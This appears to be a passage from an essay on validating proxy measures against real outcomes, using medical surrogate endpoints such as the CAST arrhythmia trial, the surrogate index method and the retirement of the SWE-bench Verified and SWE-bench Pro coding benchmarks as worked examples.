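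Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which advises on what treatments insurers should pay for, takes this uncertainty into account when deciding whether to accept a quick medical measurement in place of the outcome patients care about. According to *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), the institute considers a result highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. To meet that standard, a correlation of 0.90 would have to be based on about 86 systems. Most AI evaluators have fewer, so they should usually report the interval and treat the measure as provisional.

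Some evaluators compare a new score with other scores instead of with outcomes. This is easier, but the evidence is much weaker because two scores may agree for the wrong reason. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight unreliable benchmarks, and compared the rankings from the rest. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different concepts should agree less (*discriminant validity*).

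A shared scoring format mattered about twice as much as a shared concept in predicting how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail by being biased or by reasoning badly.

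Weak correlations don't prove that a benchmark is bad, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. General ability may also raise a model's scores on most tests, and the main comparisons did not control for this. But the results are a good reason not to validate one multiple-choice test against another.

### Step 5: raise the proxy and see whether the target rises

Even a high correlation between the score and the target doesn't show that a change raising the score will improve a system. The direct test is to raise the score on purpose and measure the target.

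Suppose the publishing house finds that editors whose agreement with the archive is ten points higher have eight more successful books per hundred. It then coaches a random half of its new editors on the old editors' preferences. Coaching raises their agreement by ten points, but 31 per cent of their books succeed, compared with 30 per cent for the uncoached new editors. With 500 books in each group, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so coaching very probably raised the success rate by much less than the expected eight points.

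Medical researchers have thought about this problem for decades because they often can't wait for the outcome they care about. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid one: once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

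P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. The criterion is demanding because the surrogate must reflect the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

Agreement with human moves fails this criterion for changes in a chess program's search. The program Allie had the same agreement score with two kinds of search, but its rating against strong players differed by 210 points between them.

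The best-known failure of a proxy measure in medicine comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent irregular heartbeats. Certain drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

The researchers first tried a drug on each of the 2,309 people recruited, and it improved the heartbeats of 75 per cent. They then randomly assigned those patients, all of whom had already improved on the surrogate measure, to continue with the drug or take a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs even increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which they were supposed to reduce.

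The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, summarised by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later sometimes extended this finding to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Any validation result, favourable or not, calls for the same caution when it is applied to cases outside the study.

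Weir and Taylor describe three ways a surrogate can fail. It may accompany the disease without causing the bad outcome, it may lie on only one of several routes to that outcome, or the treatment may do harm by a route that does not involve the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that data can satisfy Prentice's criterion without a causal link between the surrogate and the outcome if something else influences both.

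Weir and Taylor also set out three levels of evidence for a surrogate, which carry over well to other fields:

- At the lowest level, the link is plausible. Experts are usually right, so matching them should be a good sign.
- At the middle level, the surrogate and the outcome go together in observed cases, which is what the comparison of rankings in step 4 can show.
- At the highest level, randomised trials show that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

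Even regulators often accept less than the highest level of evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US approvals of cancer drugs that relied on surrogates. The review found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61 per cent of the approvals, and a consistently high correlation for only 5 per cent. They also cite a comparison in which trials with surrogate endpoints reported effects 28 to 48 per cent larger than trials with final outcomes. The trials tested different treatments, so part of that gap may have other causes.

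One experiment is rarely enough, because a measure can respond correctly to one kind of change and wrongly to another. An evaluator of AI systems should try, one at a time, the changes developers are likely to make, such as more training data, a new input or a different search method.

### When the outcome takes years

Sometimes the evaluator can run the experiment but can't wait for its result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines several early results into a forecast of the late one. The method requires two datasets.

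1. In older records that contain both early and late results, the researcher fits a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones.
2. In the new experiment, the researcher measures the early results for the treated and untreated groups.
3. The researcher applies the formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

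Suppose the house randomly sends half its editors on a course. In the first three months, their books each sell 300 more copies than the other editors' books, and libraries order 50 more copies of each. In older records, each extra early sale is associated with four extra sales over five years, and each extra library order with six. The estimated five-year effect is 300 × 4 + 50 × 6 = 1,500 extra copies per book.

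The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that treatment was assigned at random, or as good as random after adjusting for known differences. The second is that Prentice's criterion holds for all the early results together, which it would not if the course taught editors to pick books that sell quickly and are then forgotten. The third, *comparability*, is that early results predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. This would fail if readers' habits had changed since the older records.

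Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of follow-up data. In Riverside, random assignment to the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The team set aside Riverside's long-term results and fitted the formula to data on 13,725 people in three other places. Using only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records from Riverside, the formula produced an estimate close to the true effect, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller. The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so assuming that the early gain would last would have overestimated it.

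This is encouraging, but it is only one programme, and the test was easier than many real ones because the first six quarters made up a sixth of the nine years being averaged. An evaluator forecasting whether a research idea will matter in ten years has not already seen part of the outcome.

The second assumption is the most worrying because researchers can't test it with the two data sets when the older records lack the treatment and the experiment lacks the long-term result. If it fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data alone are consistent with an effect of any size. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several past studies. Someone who evaluates research ideas could start one by recording early measures for every project and checking them against long-term results years later.

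### Step 6: keep an outcome audit that nobody is rewarded on

A measure that passes these tests can still become unreliable once people or systems start trying to raise it. The evaluator can detect this by continuing to collect outcomes for a small random sample of decisions. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) similarly advise medical researchers whose main result is a surrogate to consider collecting the final outcome as well. Doing so helps later researchers validate the surrogate and may reveal harms.

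Nobody's pay, promotion or training should depend on the audit. If a developer keeps whichever version does best on it, the audit becomes another score that the developer is selecting for. The safest arrangement is to have someone with no role in choosing the systems run the audit and report only whether the measure still works.

The audit has to be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose 60 per cent of choices turned out well when the house adopted its measure, and it now checks 100 random choices every quarter. The standard error is about five points, so a fall to 50 per cent in one quarter would be a warning but could still be chance. After four quarters at that level, the standard error would be 2.5 points and chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation. Auditing 25 choices a quarter would take four times as long to reach the same confidence.

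### Step 7: decide in advance when to retire the measure

People who have used a measure for years have reasons to keep it. Dropping it makes old results hard to compare with new ones, and someone may have built a reputation on a high score. Agreeing on the conditions for dropping it is easier before anyone knows who will benefit.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a good measure can become less useful over time. It has 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers screened the problems, and AI companies soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

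In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them (about 82).

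The most common fault was a test that accepted only the original programmer's approach. In one case, the tests called a new function, `get_annotation`, whose name wasn't in the problem description. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave the function another name. Such a test partly measures agreement with a past choice, even though it looks like a measure of results.

The other reason was contamination. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter it had memorized from a later version of the software.

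If no honest solution can pass the 82 faulty problems, a flawless programmer who has never seen the answers would score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, which left little room for real progress. A model that remembered the answers could also outscore a flawless programmer who had not seen them. OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so an outside opinion is useful. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

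OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers judged 34.1 per cent of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 27.4 per cent.

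Even by the lower count, a model that passed 80.3 per cent of the benchmark must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7 per cent of it. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. A broken test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and readers can't tell from a high score which has happened.

An evaluator could write down rules such as these on the day a measure comes into use:

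- When the best score passes 70 per cent, audit the failures to find out how high an honest score can go.
- When the best score comes within five points of that limit, stop using the measure to rank the leaders.
- If the outcome audit finds a clear decline two years running, stop selecting or training on the measure.
- If systems or applicants have seen the answers, replace the test items and validate the new ones.

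Setting the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values. A retired measure may still be useful for a less demanding task. For example, a benchmark that can no longer separate the best models might still identify a very weak one.

### Is validation worth the cost?

The obvious objection to validating a measure is that it costs too much. The NIH, the main US agency for medical research, points out that trials with surrogate endpoints are easier, faster and cheaper, largely because they need fewer patients. An evaluator with a small budget may reasonably ask why they should spend it on checking a measure instead of improving the product.

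Whether a trial is worth running depends on how much a wrong decision would cost. In the hiring example, the better rule selected 150 good employees a year and the recruiters selected 120. If a good employee is worth $20,000 more to the firm than a poor one, keeping the recruiters' method loses $600,000 on each year's intake, or $1.8 million over three years. Trial jobs for 25 rejected applicants, at $15,000 each, would cost $375,000 even if those people did no useful work. The trial is therefore worth running if it has more than about a one in five chance of turning a wrong decision into a right one.

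A firm that hires ten people a year would lose only about $90,000 over the same three years. It should skip the trial and perhaps use a method that larger employers have validated for similar jobs.

Validation can also be fairly cheap. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips for their whole study, which comes to about $4,200 at an assumed $4 an hour, not counting the researchers' time. They have published their results, so the builder of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results.

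The stakes can be far higher in medicine. The CAST trial revealed the danger of two drugs by comparing about 1,500 people. At the trial's death rates, giving those drugs to 100,000 similar patients would have led to about 4,800 extra deaths in ten months.

Waiting for perfect evidence also has drawbacks. In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, US regulators began to approve some drugs for serious illnesses on surrogate evidence, because patients could not wait for longer trials. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of conditional approval, in which regulators make a treatment available on surrogate evidence and reassess it once a trial has measured the final outcome. Similarly, an evaluator can at first use a promising measure only for decisions that are easy to reverse, and set a date in advance for comparing it with results.
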